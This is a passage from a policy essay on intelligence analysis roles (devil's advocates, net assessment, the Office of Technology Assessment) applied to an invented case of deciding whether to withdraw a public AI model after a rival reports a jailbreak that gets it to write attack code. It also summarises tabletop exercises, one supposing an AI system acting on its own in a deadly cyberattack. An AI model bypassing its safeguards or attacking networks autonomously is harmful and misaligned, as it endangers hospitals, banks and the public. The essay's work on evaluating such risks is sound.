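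As far as outsiders know, officials had no such record in June. An "undetermined" option is also valuable because it lets assessors admit that the tests were inconclusive. The memo estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards, and suggests a one-year pilot if Congress won't pay for more.

It concedes that adding another organisation will take time, which matters when the government has at most 30 days with a model. The centres would also be less independent than they sound. They depend on money from the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so a centre that often contradicted the NSA might worry about its next contract.

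The assessors would also use benchmarks the government had chosen. A second laboratory can catch a wrong score, but if the benchmark measures the wrong ability, both laboratories will get the same misleading result. The assessors could list dangers they noticed that the benchmark doesn't cover, and the NSA's director could explain in writing any decision that departs from their report, but the memo requires neither.

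## What survived, what was ignored, and why

Since 1973 the American, Israeli, Dutch and British governments have set up or seriously considered at least fifteen structured analysis roles. They began in very different ways:

| Role | Trigger | Sponsor | Legal basis | Place in the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colby's devil's advocate, US (1973–75) | 1973 war | William Colby, head of the CIA | None | Never settled |
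| Office of Net Assessment, US (1973) | Soviet rivalry | Henry Kissinger, James Schlesinger | Pentagon directive; later a law on its reporting line | Under the secretary of defense until 2025 |
| Israeli review department (1974) | 1973 war | Heads of military intelligence | Military orders | Inside military intelligence |
| Team B, US (1976) | Belief that estimates were too mild | President's advisory board | None | Temporary outside panels |
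| Senior Review Panel, US (1977) | None known | CIA | None known | Under the CIA's head of analysis |
| Red Cell, US (2001) | September 2001 attacks | George Tenet, head of the CIA | None known | Inside the CIA |
| Army red-team school, US (by 2006) | Wars after 2001 | US Army | None known | Training school |
| Analytic standards, US (2007) | Iraq | Congress | 2004 Act and Directive 203 | ODNI, over all agencies |
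| Analytic standards, Britain (after 2004) | Iraq | Butler review | No statute | Cabinet Office |
| Structured techniques, mainly US (spread after 2004) | Iraq | Agency training schools | None for any one technique | Each analyst's choice |
| Dutch devil's advocate (2008) | None known | Defence intelligence service | None known | Under the service's director |
| Classified prediction market, US (2010) | None known | Intelligence agencies | None known | A website apart from the daily brief |
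| Forecasting tournament, US (2011) | None known | IARPA | None known | Outside research teams |
| Abbottabad review, US (2011) | One pending raid | Michael Leiter | None | Counterterrorism analysts new to the case |
| Cosmic Bazaar, Britain (2020) | None known | Head of intelligence assessment | No statute | Cabinet Office |

Their results differ as much as their origins:

| Role | Product | Link to a named decision | Fate | Evidence of better judgement |
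|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colby's devil's advocate | Studies and memos | None | Never created | None |
| Office of Net Assessment | Long comparisons, commissioned studies | "Competitive strategies", 1986 | Abolished in 2025, then restored at a lower rank | Right to doubt an early CIA figure; no scored record |
| Israeli review department | Rival theses, reviews | None known | Still working after fifty years | Hits and misses, unscored |
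| Team B | Rival estimate | None; it shifted public debate | Ended in 1976 | Largely wrong on Soviet objectives |
| Senior Review Panel | Reviews of major papers | None known | Still working in 1982 | None known |
| Red Cell | Short speculative memos | None known | Long-lived; present status secret | Praise on Libya, details secret |
| Army red-team school | Trained staff | None known | Apparently closed in 2021 | None known |
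| Analytic standards, US | Rules, marks, training | Venezuela assessment held firm in 2025; policy unchanged | In force | Marks rose; accuracy untested |
| Analytic standards, Britain | Probability yardstick, training | None known | In force | Untested |
| Structured techniques | Matrices, scenarios | None known | Still taught | Little or none for competing hypotheses |
| Dutch devil's advocate | Reviews | None known | Survived at least twelve years | None known |
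| Classified prediction market | Prices | None known | Closed in 2020 | Beat ordinary reports in one disputed study |
| Forecasting tournament | Scored probabilities | None | Ended in 2015 | Strong, from randomised trials |
| Abbottabad review | A probability of 30 or 40 per cent | Bin Laden raid, 2011 | Ended with the decision | Further from the truth than the other estimates |
| Cosmic Bazaar | Scored probabilities | None known | Active in its first year; later status unclear | No public comparison |

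"None known" means that no answer appears in public documents or testimony, though one may exist in secret records. On the public record, only the Office of Net Assessment and the Abbottabad review have a clear link to a principal's decision. Only the forecasting tournament has strong evidence of better judgement, and its forecasters served no principal.

### Four explanations

A fresh failure and a committed sponsor don't always produce a structured analysis role, though people who study these roles often suppose they do. Tenet started the Red Cell within hours of deciding he wanted one, and Congress legislated for analytic standards after Iraq. But Colby's devil's advocate had both conditions and was never created. Arguing that Colby can't have been committed would be circular, because it infers his commitment from the outcome. The difference in method explains more, since Tenet gave an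 order, while Colby's staff asked the managers whose papers the advocate would criticise, and most of them objected. The Office of Net Assessment also shows that a government can create a role without a disaster.

Legal backing does not always keep a role in existence, but it can help people use it. ODNI's standards have lasted, and the training and marking have continued through several changes of director. Congress had required the director of the Office of Net Assessment to report straight to the secretary of defense, but Pete Hegseth abolished the post anyway. The analysts who refused to rewrite the Venezuela assessment were following a rule in ODNI's standards that bound them and that their superiors had not repealed. A law seems to help when someone inside is willing to cite it or someone in Congress is willing to enforce it. A role can also last without one, as the Israeli department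 has for half a century on military orders.

A low budget might also protect a unit by giving budget-cutters no reason to look at it. That could explain how the Office of Net Assessment survived several rounds of Pentagon cuts, but the prediction market ran on play money and analysts' spare time and still closed after ten years, despite a fairly good record. Low cost protects a unit only from people looking for savings. It can even be a weakness, because a small unit has few employees, contractors or regular readers who would protest if it closed.

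The remaining explanation would be that roles survive by not threatening the offices they check. Managers who spoke to Colby's staff in 1974 unintentionally suggested this by favouring the versions of the role least likely to affect their analysts. The Red Cell was still writing memos six years after Tenet left, even though he had told its members to annoy senior analysts, but it mostly hurt only their pride. Like every other role in the tables, it could not stop another office's paper or cost anyone a job. Governments have never tried the more threatening option of giving a reviewer the power to block a report, so nobody knows how long such a role would last.

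### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and closed it 23 years later. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* traces the idea to members who felt that the president had all the scientists. Representative Charles Mosher told the House that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". No particular failure prompted Congress to create the office. It was meant to give Congress early warning of the good and bad effects of new technologies. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, supervised it.

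The early directors of the US Office of Technology Assessment struggled. One of them, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of priorities, hoping to shape policy, and soon left. John Gibbons, who took over in 1979, refused to endorse legislation and had his staff set out options instead. By 1991, a joint study by two think tanks, one conservative and one centrist, found that members of both parties considered the office highly credible.

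Members of Congress did not always find the Office of Technology Assessment useful. A full assessment could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, complained that reports often arrived well after the decision. Republicans also remembered a 1984 study of Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield, which the physicist Ashton Carter, a future secretary of defense, wrote for the office. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the office's staff of trying to discredit the plan. Rush Holt, a physicist and later a Democratic congressman, thought the staff had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed.

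In 1995 a new Republican majority ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment. Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, praised the office's "invaluable service" but said that other congressional agencies did the same work. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an article from the months before the closure, links such complaints to very similar ones made before the office existed. Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the office, so the law still provides for a director, a board and an advisory council, though none of these exists now.

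That is stronger evidence against the value of legal protection than anything in the tables. Low cost did not protect the Office of Technology Assessment either. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*, it had about 200 staff and $22 million in 1995, while the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had 3,250 employees in 2019. A majority that had promised to cut congressional staff could keep its promise and lose little by closing the smaller body outright. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024), from Harvard's Ash Center, calls the saving "largely symbolic".

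The office had also tried hard not to threaten anybody. Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* treats this neutrality as a sensible strategy for experts who serve many masters at once. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) argues that it left the office with few enemies but nobody to defend it, and that a more partisan office might have survived on one party's support. That is doubtful, because control of Congress changes hands and an office aligned with the Democrats would have been an even easier target in 1995. The argument is more useful in showing that an office needs readers who would notice its absence, and reports that come after the vote don't create them.

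Some of the work resumed in another form in 2019, when the Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team. The team grew from 49 people to more than 100, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Kevin Kosar, who has long argued for reviving the old office, calls the team "better than nothing". The *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026), from NSCEB, a national security commission on biotechnology, describes a draft bill that would give the team a basis in statute, which the old office had from the start.

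### Britain's Central Policy Review Staff

Edward Heath, the British prime minister, created the Central Policy Review Staff in 1971 because ministers argued from their own departments' briefs and nobody briefed the cabinet on how the policies fitted together. It sat in the Cabinet Office and had no statutory basis. Its members, fewer than twenty, were a mix of career officials and outsiders on short contracts, and its first head was Lord Rothschild, a zoologist who had run research at Shell. The staff commented on departments' proposals before cabinet meetings, wrote long studies and periodically told ministers how far they had drifted from their strategy.

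Unlike most of the roles in the tables, the customer role has a clear link to a decision. In 1971 Rothschild proposed that government departments should commission applied research as customers, instead of leaving the choice to scientists on the research councils. The government accepted most of this in 1972 and moved part of the councils' money to departments, over strong protests from scientists. People still argue about whether British research improved as a result.

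Heath lost office in 1974, but the unit lasted another nine years, under three more prime ministers. It also survived a public quarrel over its 1977 report. The report proposed merging much of the diplomatic service with the home civil service and abolishing the British Council, which promotes British culture abroad. Diplomats were furious, and the government rejected most of the proposals but kept the unit.

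Margaret Thatcher closed Britain's Central Policy Review Staff soon after winning the 1983 election. It had embarrassed her the year before, when someone leaked its paper on ways to cut long-term public spending. The options included replacing the tax-funded health service with private insurance, and Thatcher had to assure her party that the health service was "safe with us". She lost little by closing the unit because she already had her own Policy Unit in Downing Street, whose members worked for her and not for the whole cabinet.

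This suggests that a role's survival depends less on whether it threatens the offices it checks than on whether the people in charge want to keep it. The Foreign Office could not close the unit, however angry its diplomats were, but Thatcher could. The Pentagon office and the group that wrote *Global Trends* also closed after people around the president had turned against them. The prediction market and Congress's technology office ended for a different reason: the people in charge concluded that they wouldn't miss the work.

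### Betts's argument

Principals can close a unit that embarrasses them, but ignoring it is easier. Richard Betts, a political scientist who had served on the National Security Council staff, thought this was the main cause of intelligence failures. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that leaders often dismiss correct estimates, and that better procedures for analysts cannot do much about it. He allowed that analysts also make mistakes, but thought leaders usually make the worst ones.

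He argues against procedural reform because evidence about an enemy is ambiguous, so no method can deliver certainty, and because a cure for one error tends to cause its opposite. In October 1973, American officials trusted finished analysis and explained away the raw warnings. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, they paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. A rule that corrected either mistake would have made the other more likely.

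False alarms do similar damage. In May 1973, Israel's commanders thought an Arab attack was more likely than they did that October. David Elazar, the chief of staff, took the danger seriously in May. When no attack came, he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers who told him not to worry.

Betts also doubted that reorganization helps. Israel's commission of inquiry recommended, among other things, a stronger research staff in the foreign ministry, more independence for civilian intelligence and a central unit for estimates. The United States already had versions of all of these, and the attack surprised it too. Reforms also fade as people forget the disaster, and devil's advocates need time that leaders don't have. Even as a junior member of the council's staff, Betts had never managed to read all the analysis that bore on his work.

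Betts held this view for decades. In *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of his later book for the CIA's journal, Dujmovic (2007) reports Betts's judgement that better analytic procedures bring improvement that is "marginal rather than radical". Robert Jervis, another political scientist, had examined the CIA's failure to foresee the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) argued that leaders may prefer weak intelligence because it leaves them free to follow their own instincts and gives them someone to blame afterwards. He thought this partly explained why governments rarely carry out reforms in full. It would also account for Colby's proposal and the classified market rather well.

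The best reply is that some failures are inevitable but their number can be reduced. Suppose a country faces ten surprise attacks over a century. Its analysts warn clearly of six, and its leaders act on half of those warnings, so they are ready for three attacks. They would be ready for four if better methods let the analysts warn of eight, or if the leaders acted on two-thirds of the original six warnings. With both improvements, they would be ready for about five. Leaders who don't listen reduce the value of better analysis, as Betts said, but they don't eliminate it. Being ready for one more attack in a century would repay the cost of any office in the tables many times over.

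Analysts have to get better at telling real dangers from false ones, because those who simply warn more often will end up in Elazar's position. Decades after Betts wrote, the forecasting tournament showed that this ability can improve, and its scoring penalized false alarms as well as misses.

Better analysis can also change a decision by changing how confident analysts are, even if their conclusion stays the same. Jervis thinks that good work in 2002 would have made analysts less certain that Iraq had banned weapons, but would not have persuaded them that it had none. He also thinks the United States would have gone to war anyway, and he is probably right. But a decision-maker who was less committed in advance, and who would act differently at 60 per cent confidence than at 90 per cent, would have reason to care about the difference.

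Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, compared failures with successes, which few others had done, and found that governments prevented attacks when they had precise warnings and leaders willing to act on them. This supports Betts's emphasis on the people receiving the analysis. It also weakens the claim that failures are inevitable, since some leaders evidently do listen, and governments could study why. The debate continues, and *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (2024) takes up a puzzle that follows from Betts's work, which is why major failures keep happening even though accurate signals are always present beforehand.

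Betts did support a role of this kind in his 2007 book. He wanted any major estimate to include the views of a generalist with a record of exceptional thinking, who would argue that things were about to change. Richard Shryock had proposed something similar to Colby in 1974.

### What the record can't show

The fifteen cases are few and not independent, since eleven are wholly or mainly American and three followed the same mistake over Iraq. With so few cases, patterns appear by chance. Suppose half of all roles survive whatever their features, and four roles share a feature, such as a small budget. The chance that all four survive is one in sixteen. Someone who tests four unrelated features, each shared by four roles, has about a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one that seems to guarantee survival. Each of the four explanations also contains a vague word, such as "committed" or "threatening",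 that can be interpreted to fit a case that would otherwise contradict it.

Much of the evidence for and against these roles is secret, and much of what is public comes from people who worked in the units. Krepinevich, Sternberg, Claver and Pipes all described their own work or colleagues. The best-known history of the Central Policy Review Staff, *Inside the Think Tank* (1988), is by two former members, Tessa Blackstone and William Plowden. Insiders know things that nobody else does, but they are unlikely to conclude that their office made no difference. People's claims that their superiors suppressed their work need the same caution. A review of Betts's book in The American Interest (2007) repeats a remark by Mark Lowenthal, a former senior intelligence official, that those who complain of politicisation are sometimes just the "losers in bureaucratic battles".

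Studies that start from disasters have a further flaw, which Jervis admits in his own. Finding that analysts who failed had neglected other explanations proves little until someone checks whether analysts who succeeded had neglected them too. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures at all, and the Israeli reviewer's partly correct warnings of September 2023 are hard to sort that way.

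Avoided errors are the hardest to see. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because it has lost surprise, the prediction looks wrong, and the analysts may lose credibility even though their warning helped. Simple counts of right and wrong answers can also make poor analysis look good. Betts quotes a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 and denied every year that war was coming. He boasted that he was "only wrong twice", a success rate of about 96 per cent, but he had missed both world wars.

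## Applying the record to a decision on releasing an AI model

An official deciding about an AI model could borrow something from most of the older roles. An invented case, with figures chosen to keep the sums simple, helps show what each would contribute.

A company released a model to the public on Monday. On Thursday evening a rival firm tells a senior official that its researchers have found a way past the safeguards that stop the model from helping with hacking. It sends a ten-page report on how they got the model to write attack code. Hospitals and banks already use the model to repair their software. The official can make the company withdraw the model and wants to know whether to.

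### Three explanations and the evidence

Someone who reads the report for the first time will probably ask only whether it is true. The official's staff list three explanations instead:

- **New danger.** The bypass gives attackers an ability that they can't get from any other model.
- **Nothing new.** The bypass works, but attackers could do the same with models they already have.
- **Faulty report.** The researchers made a mistake, or the bypass works only in conditions that no attacker would meet.

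Only a new danger justifies withdrawing a model. Of the possible explanations for a report, a hurried official is most likely to miss that the danger is not new, because the report is accurate even though the conclusion drawn from it is wrong.

The staff then build a table like Heuer's. For the two tests they can run, they replace "consistent" and "inconsistent" with the percentage of the time they would expect that result if the column's explanation were true.

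| Evidence | New danger | Nothing new | Faulty report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company calls the bypass minor | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Nobody has reported an attack that used the bypass | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Repeat test: a government team follows the report and gets attack code that works | 90% | 45% | 5% |
| Comparison test: weaker public models complete most of the same tasks | 30% | 75% | 75% |

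The official will hear the evidence in the top two rows within the hour, but it fits every explanation and so doesn't help to choose between them. The 30 per cent in the bottom row allows for the possibility that the tasks were too easy. If the researchers tried only simple attacks, weaker models could match the new one on those and still fall far behind on difficult ones.

The British analysts who used Heuer's method on the four tribes mostly ignored how common each tribe was. To avoid that mistake, the staff write down how likely each explanation seemed before any test. They choose 20 per cent for a new danger, 50 per cent for nothing new and 30 per cent for a faulty report.

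Anthropic and its partners have drafted four criteria for rating jailbreaks. Two measure what an attacker gains, which helps to show whether a jailbreak poses a new danger. The other two measure how easily people could find and use the technique, which affects how much harm a real danger would do. Staff should use these two to estimate what is at stake, and keep that estimate separate from the probability that the danger is real.

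### The arithmetic

Suppose withdrawing a model does 1 unit of harm whether or not the model poses a new danger, because hospitals and banks lose a tool they were using. If the danger is real, withdrawal also prevents 4 units of harm. The expected harm from leaving the model up is therefore 4 times the probability of a new danger, so withdrawal does less expected harm only when that probability is above 25 per cent.

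On Friday the government team repeats the bypass and gets working attack code. The chance of this result was 90 per cent if there is a new danger and 30 per cent if there isn't. The 30 per cent is the average of the chances under the other two explanations, 45 and 5 per cent, weighted by how likely each explanation was. Because the result is three times as likely if the danger is real, the odds of a new danger rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43 per cent.

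On Sunday the comparison test shows that weaker models can complete most of the same tasks. That result has a 30 per cent chance if the danger is real and a 75 per cent chance if it isn't, so the odds of danger are multiplied by 0.4. They fall from 3:4 to 1.2:4, which is a probability of 23 per cent.

| | Chance of a new danger | Average cost of leaving the model up | Cost of withdrawal | Better choice |
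|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, report arrives | 20% | 0.80 | 1 | Leave it up |
| Friday, bypass works again | 43% | 1.71 | 1 | Withdraw |
| Sunday, weaker models do the same | 23% | 0.92 | 1 | Leave it up |

The choice depends on the comparison test. If the weaker models had failed, the chance of a new danger would have risen to 68 per cent. On Friday, before running the test, the staff can calculate the probability that would follow from each result, and they should give the official both figures. They should add that they have low confidence in Friday's estimate, because a weekend's work will raise or lower it substantially. Directive 203 and Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2014) both treat confidence as separate from probability.

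The official also has to decide whether to leave the model up between Friday and Sunday. Suppose a withdrawal would last 20 days, and both its cost and the harm it avoids build up evenly. Taking the model down for two days would cost 0.1 and avoid an average of 0.17, so the official should withdraw it on Friday and restore it on Sunday. But if customers who lose the model overnight stop trusting it, most of the cost comes at once. If two days offline cost 0.5, it would be better to leave the model up until the result arrives.

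### What each role would add

| Role | Within hours | Within days | By day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written standards | One page with the source and its interests, the three explanations and the 20 per cent | A new page that explains what changed | Published reasons, and conditions for any restriction |
| Challenger | Asks what the staff have missed and gives an honest estimate | Checks whether the comparison tasks were too easy | Reviews how the decision went |
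| Scored forecasts | Probabilities for each test result | Scores for those forecasts | A probability that an open model will match this one within 90 days |
| Net assessment | An existing paper on what rivals' models can do | A short memo on who gains from a withdrawal | An estimate of how long a restriction would be useful |

The challenger would make the most difference on the first evening. The staff have a worrying report and a team ready to repeat the bypass, and they would naturally treat a successful repeat as confirmation. The challenger's job is to ask whether other models can do the same. If nobody asks, nobody runs the comparison test, and the official withdraws the model on Friday and keeps it down. Richard Shryock conceived the role this way. An Israeli-style *ipcha* paper would help less, because the official needs an estimate that somebody holds.

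Applying the standards would take the staff an hour or two. They would have to write that the report came from a rival that would gain customers if the model were withdrawn. That doesn't make the report false, but the official should know it before deciding.

Forecasts add little on the first evening. Net assessment can help only if it was done in advance, since Andrew Marshall's full comparisons took years. An official in June could use a paper written that spring to see which open models come close to this one, and therefore how likely "nothing new" was before any test.

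### Exercises with officials

Officials in several countries have played through invented AI crises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the three exercises closest to this case. RAND's European arm developed them with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks.

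The players had no reliable way to test the model and had to rely on what its developer told them. They also had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure, because their government had funded it. Halfway through, a competitor released an equally capable open model with few safeguards. The players lost their leverage over the first model, and the invented case's claim of "nothing new" became true during the crisis.

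*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025), by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes four two-hour exercises in which American players acted as the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. Players who blamed China wanted to treat the attack as an act of war and deter further moves near Taiwan. Those who suspected an AI system acting on its own wanted China's help to lock down networks at once. They could not do both, so they asked for a way to analyse AI models and trace attacks quickly, and noted that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies.

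They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of power and water systems. Officials facing a jailbreak could do the same. Suppose the company in the invented case can build a filter that blocks the technique. The filter prevents three-quarters of the harm but refuses some harmless requests, a loss of 0.2. At a 23 per cent chance of danger, the total average loss is 0.43, less than half that of either leaving the model alone or withdrawing it. The filter would still be better than withdrawal at a 43 per cent chance. It would take days or weeks to build, so the official would still need to decide what to do in the meantime, but officials arguing about whether to withdraw the model can easily overlook an option like this.

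A later set of exercises concerned an AI-designed virus that escaped by accident and caused a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten sessions with 119 participants. It found that players' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI had made biological weapons somewhat easier to build or had changed the threat completely. Players also repeatedly disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people misusing them. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, helped run a one-day scenario exercise in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

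These exercises show what officials say they lack, but not whether having it would improve their decisions. Only 17 of the 50 players in the cyberattack exercises had held government posts, by the researchers' count, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The researchers who watched also decided which issues had mattered most.

RAND could test the roles, because it already runs the same scenario many times. It could randomly assign half the groups a challenger and a completed evidence table, let the others work as they like, and count how many groups in each half asked for a comparison test before they decided. RAND's centre for these games says in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of simulations, so it would not need many extra sessions. It does not appear to have published such an experiment.

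### What carries over badly

Officials deciding about AI mostly depend on what a company chooses to show them, whereas the CIA's analysts of the Soviet Union had to find out what a rival was hiding. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for outside reviews of AI companies. At the lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice, reviewers rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest level, reviewers could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out a review at either of the top two levels. An official who receives a reassuring assessment should therefore ask how much of it relies on unverified claims from the company.

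The invented case is easier than most in this respect because the model is already public, so the government can run both tests without the company's help. Before a release, it would need the company's permission to begin testing.

Analysis of AI models also goes out of date much faster. The Institute for Progress cites evidence that the length of software task that models can complete doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate it grows by about 10 per cent during a 30-day review and elevenfold in two years, a short time for one of Marshall's comparisons. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can mislead within days or weeks, and want auditors to state the conditions under which each audit stops being valid. Withdrawal orders need an end point for the same reason, because once anyone can download a model that does the same things, the restriction has the same drawbacks as before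 but protects nobody.

There is also no good evidence about the harm the official hopes to avoid. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that researchers have spent three years testing what models could do and far less time collecting reports of what attackers do with them. It thinks officials should now assume that attackers use AI, and ask how much it adds to their abilities and what damage results. Until somebody gathers that evidence, any figure a real official would use is a guess, like the 4 in the invented case.

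Few people have both a security clearance and the skill to test a frontier model, and officials cannot hire them at short notice. American surveillance courts have partly addressed the same shortage. A 2015 law requires them to keep a list of at least five outsiders whom judges can ask for advice. EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* reports that there were twelve by 2023, including both lawyers and technical specialists. Governments could keep a similar list of AI specialists and clear them in advance.

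A principal may also not want to be challenged, as Betts and Jervis found in older cases. AI could make this worse. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes how treating an issue as a threat to survival justifies "a narrower circle of decision-making" with less debate and oversight. The order against Fable 5 was such a case. When the circle narrows, a challenger inside it is more useful than usual but less likely to be included.

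### What may work better

Model tests give results quickly, and other people can repeat them. Nobody could rerun the autumn of 1973 to see whether a different reading of Egyptian exercises would have proved correct. In the invented case, the staff can make a forecast on Friday and score it on Sunday. Their own table implies a 56 per cent chance that weaker models would complete the tasks. If they had forecast that figure, their Brier score would be 0.19.

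The decisions also recur. If officials forecast ten test results for each of 15 models a year, they would have 150 scored forecasts, slightly more than the 125 or so questions a year in IARPA's tournament. They would also learn what share of jailbreak reports turn out to be serious. The 20 per cent starting estimate of that share is the weakest number in the example, and after 30 or 40 reports officials could replace it with the observed rate.

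Officials need this feedback. Jeffrey Friedman collected more than 60,000 judgements from about 1,900 national security officials in over forty NATO member and partner countries. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only about 60 per cent of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). Their average Brier score on those statements would be 0.33, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50 per cent. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) adds that they were especially prone to false positives, and that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

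That tendency matters here because a false positive means withdrawing a model needlessly. If a frightened official started with an estimate of 40 per cent instead of 20, the same two tests would leave it at 44 per cent, and the official would keep the model offline despite Sunday's reassuring result. A record of past reports would be the best way to avoid starting too high.

Test results only measure what a model can do in a laboratory, and no score can establish whether withdrawing a model prevented an attack. There is some danger that officials will come to care most about the questions that are easy to score.

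### Objections

These steps need not delay an urgent decision much. The one-page note would take an hour or two, and an official who fears sudden, irreversible harm can put the harm avoided higher than 4 and act at once. Acting at once is no reason to skip the comparison test, which can run while the model is offline.

The charge of false precision is more serious, because nobody can estimate such things to within two percentage points. In the example, the official leaves the model up because 23 is less than 25. If the staff had started at 22 per cent instead of 20, the final estimate would have been just over 25 and the official would have withdrawn the model. If the harm avoided were 5 instead of 4, withdrawal would be justified above 20 per cent, so the official would withdraw the model even at the original estimate of 23.

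But the numbers show how close the choice is, which an official who had heard only that a new danger was "unlikely" would not know. On Sunday the two options differ by 0.08 of a unit, so the official can choose either without much risk of a serious mistake, and should look hard for something better, such as the filter.

Experiments give some support for using numerical probabilities. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that national security professionals who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. But when people had to estimate the probabilities themselves, numbers made their overconfidence worse, particularly among the least accurate. This suggests that trained staff with a record of scored forecasts should supply the probability, and the official should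 decide how to weigh the harm of an attack against the loss to hospitals and banks, since that is partly a political judgement.

Companies could capture the process in several ways. A developer can submit only the evidence that suits it, a rival can report a weakness to hurt a competitor, and a tester may hope for a job at either. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between the industry and auditing, and use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. These rules would suit government testers and outside challengers too. But they would do little to change the fact that companies employ most of the experts, so officials depend on people who used to work for a developer or would like to.

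The objection best supported by the record is that officials can use analysis to justify a choice they have already made. A table of percentages could give them the same false comfort that Alexander George feared from devil's advocacy. An official who has already promised a withdrawal can easily find staff to produce percentages that support it.

One safeguard is to make the official commit beforehand. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could be adapted for this. It requires decision-makers to show that they understand the case for a system's safety. They must be able to explain the argument, reason with it, predict what follows from it, challenge it and revise it, and must write down what they don't understand and whether that matters. Barrett and colleagues worry that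 AI tools now make it easy to produce a convincing safety document that nobody has understood.

The method has been tried on two cases, one of them a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code. Nobody has yet taken the tests designed for the decision-maker, so it isn't known whether they work or whether a cabinet secretary would complete them. One question would be enough for the invented case: "What result on Sunday would make you restore the model?" If the official can't name one on Friday, the comparison test will not affect the decision.

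### Three ways to set it up

Governments could give the work to a senior post created by law, to an office in the White House, or to whoever is handling each case, under a rule that applies every time.

| | Post created by law | White House office | Rule for each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest precedent | Director of Net Assessment | Thatcher's Policy Unit | Review of foreign investments |
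| Use in the first hours | High, if somebody holds the post | High | Low, unless the rule sets a deadline in hours |
| Who can end it | Congress, though a president can leave it empty | The president, at any time | Congress or the president, depending on who made the rule |
| Main weakness | Officials can ignore its holder | Its staff depend on the person they should question | Officials can comply in form only |

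A law can create a post, but it can't ensure that the post is filled or that anyone listens to its holder. The directorship of the Office of Technology Assessment, for example, is empty. Building the expertise behind a post also takes time. The Federation of American Scientists memo on CAISI+ estimates that the body would need 80 to 150 technical staff and more than 18 months to reach full strength. By then, it would be at least as good as any other design at running the two tests over a weekend.

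An office in the White House would hear about the report first and reach the president fastest, but a new president could close it on the first day. Thatcher's decision to keep her own Policy Unit suggests that such an office lasts as long as it suits the leader it serves.

A rule requiring analysis for each decision has the best precedent, which is the U.S. process for reviewing foreign purchases of American companies. The U.S. Code requires the director of national intelligence to analyse any threat posed by each purchase the reviewing committee examines. The director must include the views of the relevant agencies, say where intelligence is missing, and deliver the analysis within 30 days. The committee has to let the director follow the agencies' analytic standards. The director sits on the committee but has no vote and no policy role. If the director has analysed the same buyer in the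 past 12 months, the director may submit a shorter note.

The arrangement fits Kent's view that analysts should attend the discussion but take no part in the decision. It also works well for recurring cases. But its existence doesn't show that it improves the committee's decisions, and 30 days is far too long for a model that is already public. A version for AI would need a one-page note within 24 hours and a full analysis within about a week.

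The surveillance courts show how such a rule can fail. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013, critics complained that judges heard only the government's side. The 2015 law required the courts to appoint an outside adviser in any case that raised a new or significant question of law, unless the judge found an appointment inappropriate. Patel and Koreh (2022), in *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts*, examined five years of published decisions and called the record "mixed at best". Judges appointed nobody in several cases that plainly seemed to raise new questions, and they mostly sided with the government even when they did appoint advisers.

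The advisers still had some effect. Judges had to answer privacy arguments they might otherwise not have heard, and outsiders could criticise the decisions that became public. The prospect of an adviser may also have deterred some requests. A court report quoted in emptywheel's *In 2017 the Government Withdrew Three FISA Collection Requests* (2018) describes three cases in 2017 in which judges told the government they were considering an appointment, and the government then dropped its request. The government may have had other reasons, but officials who expect a challenge have cause to drop their weakest proposals.

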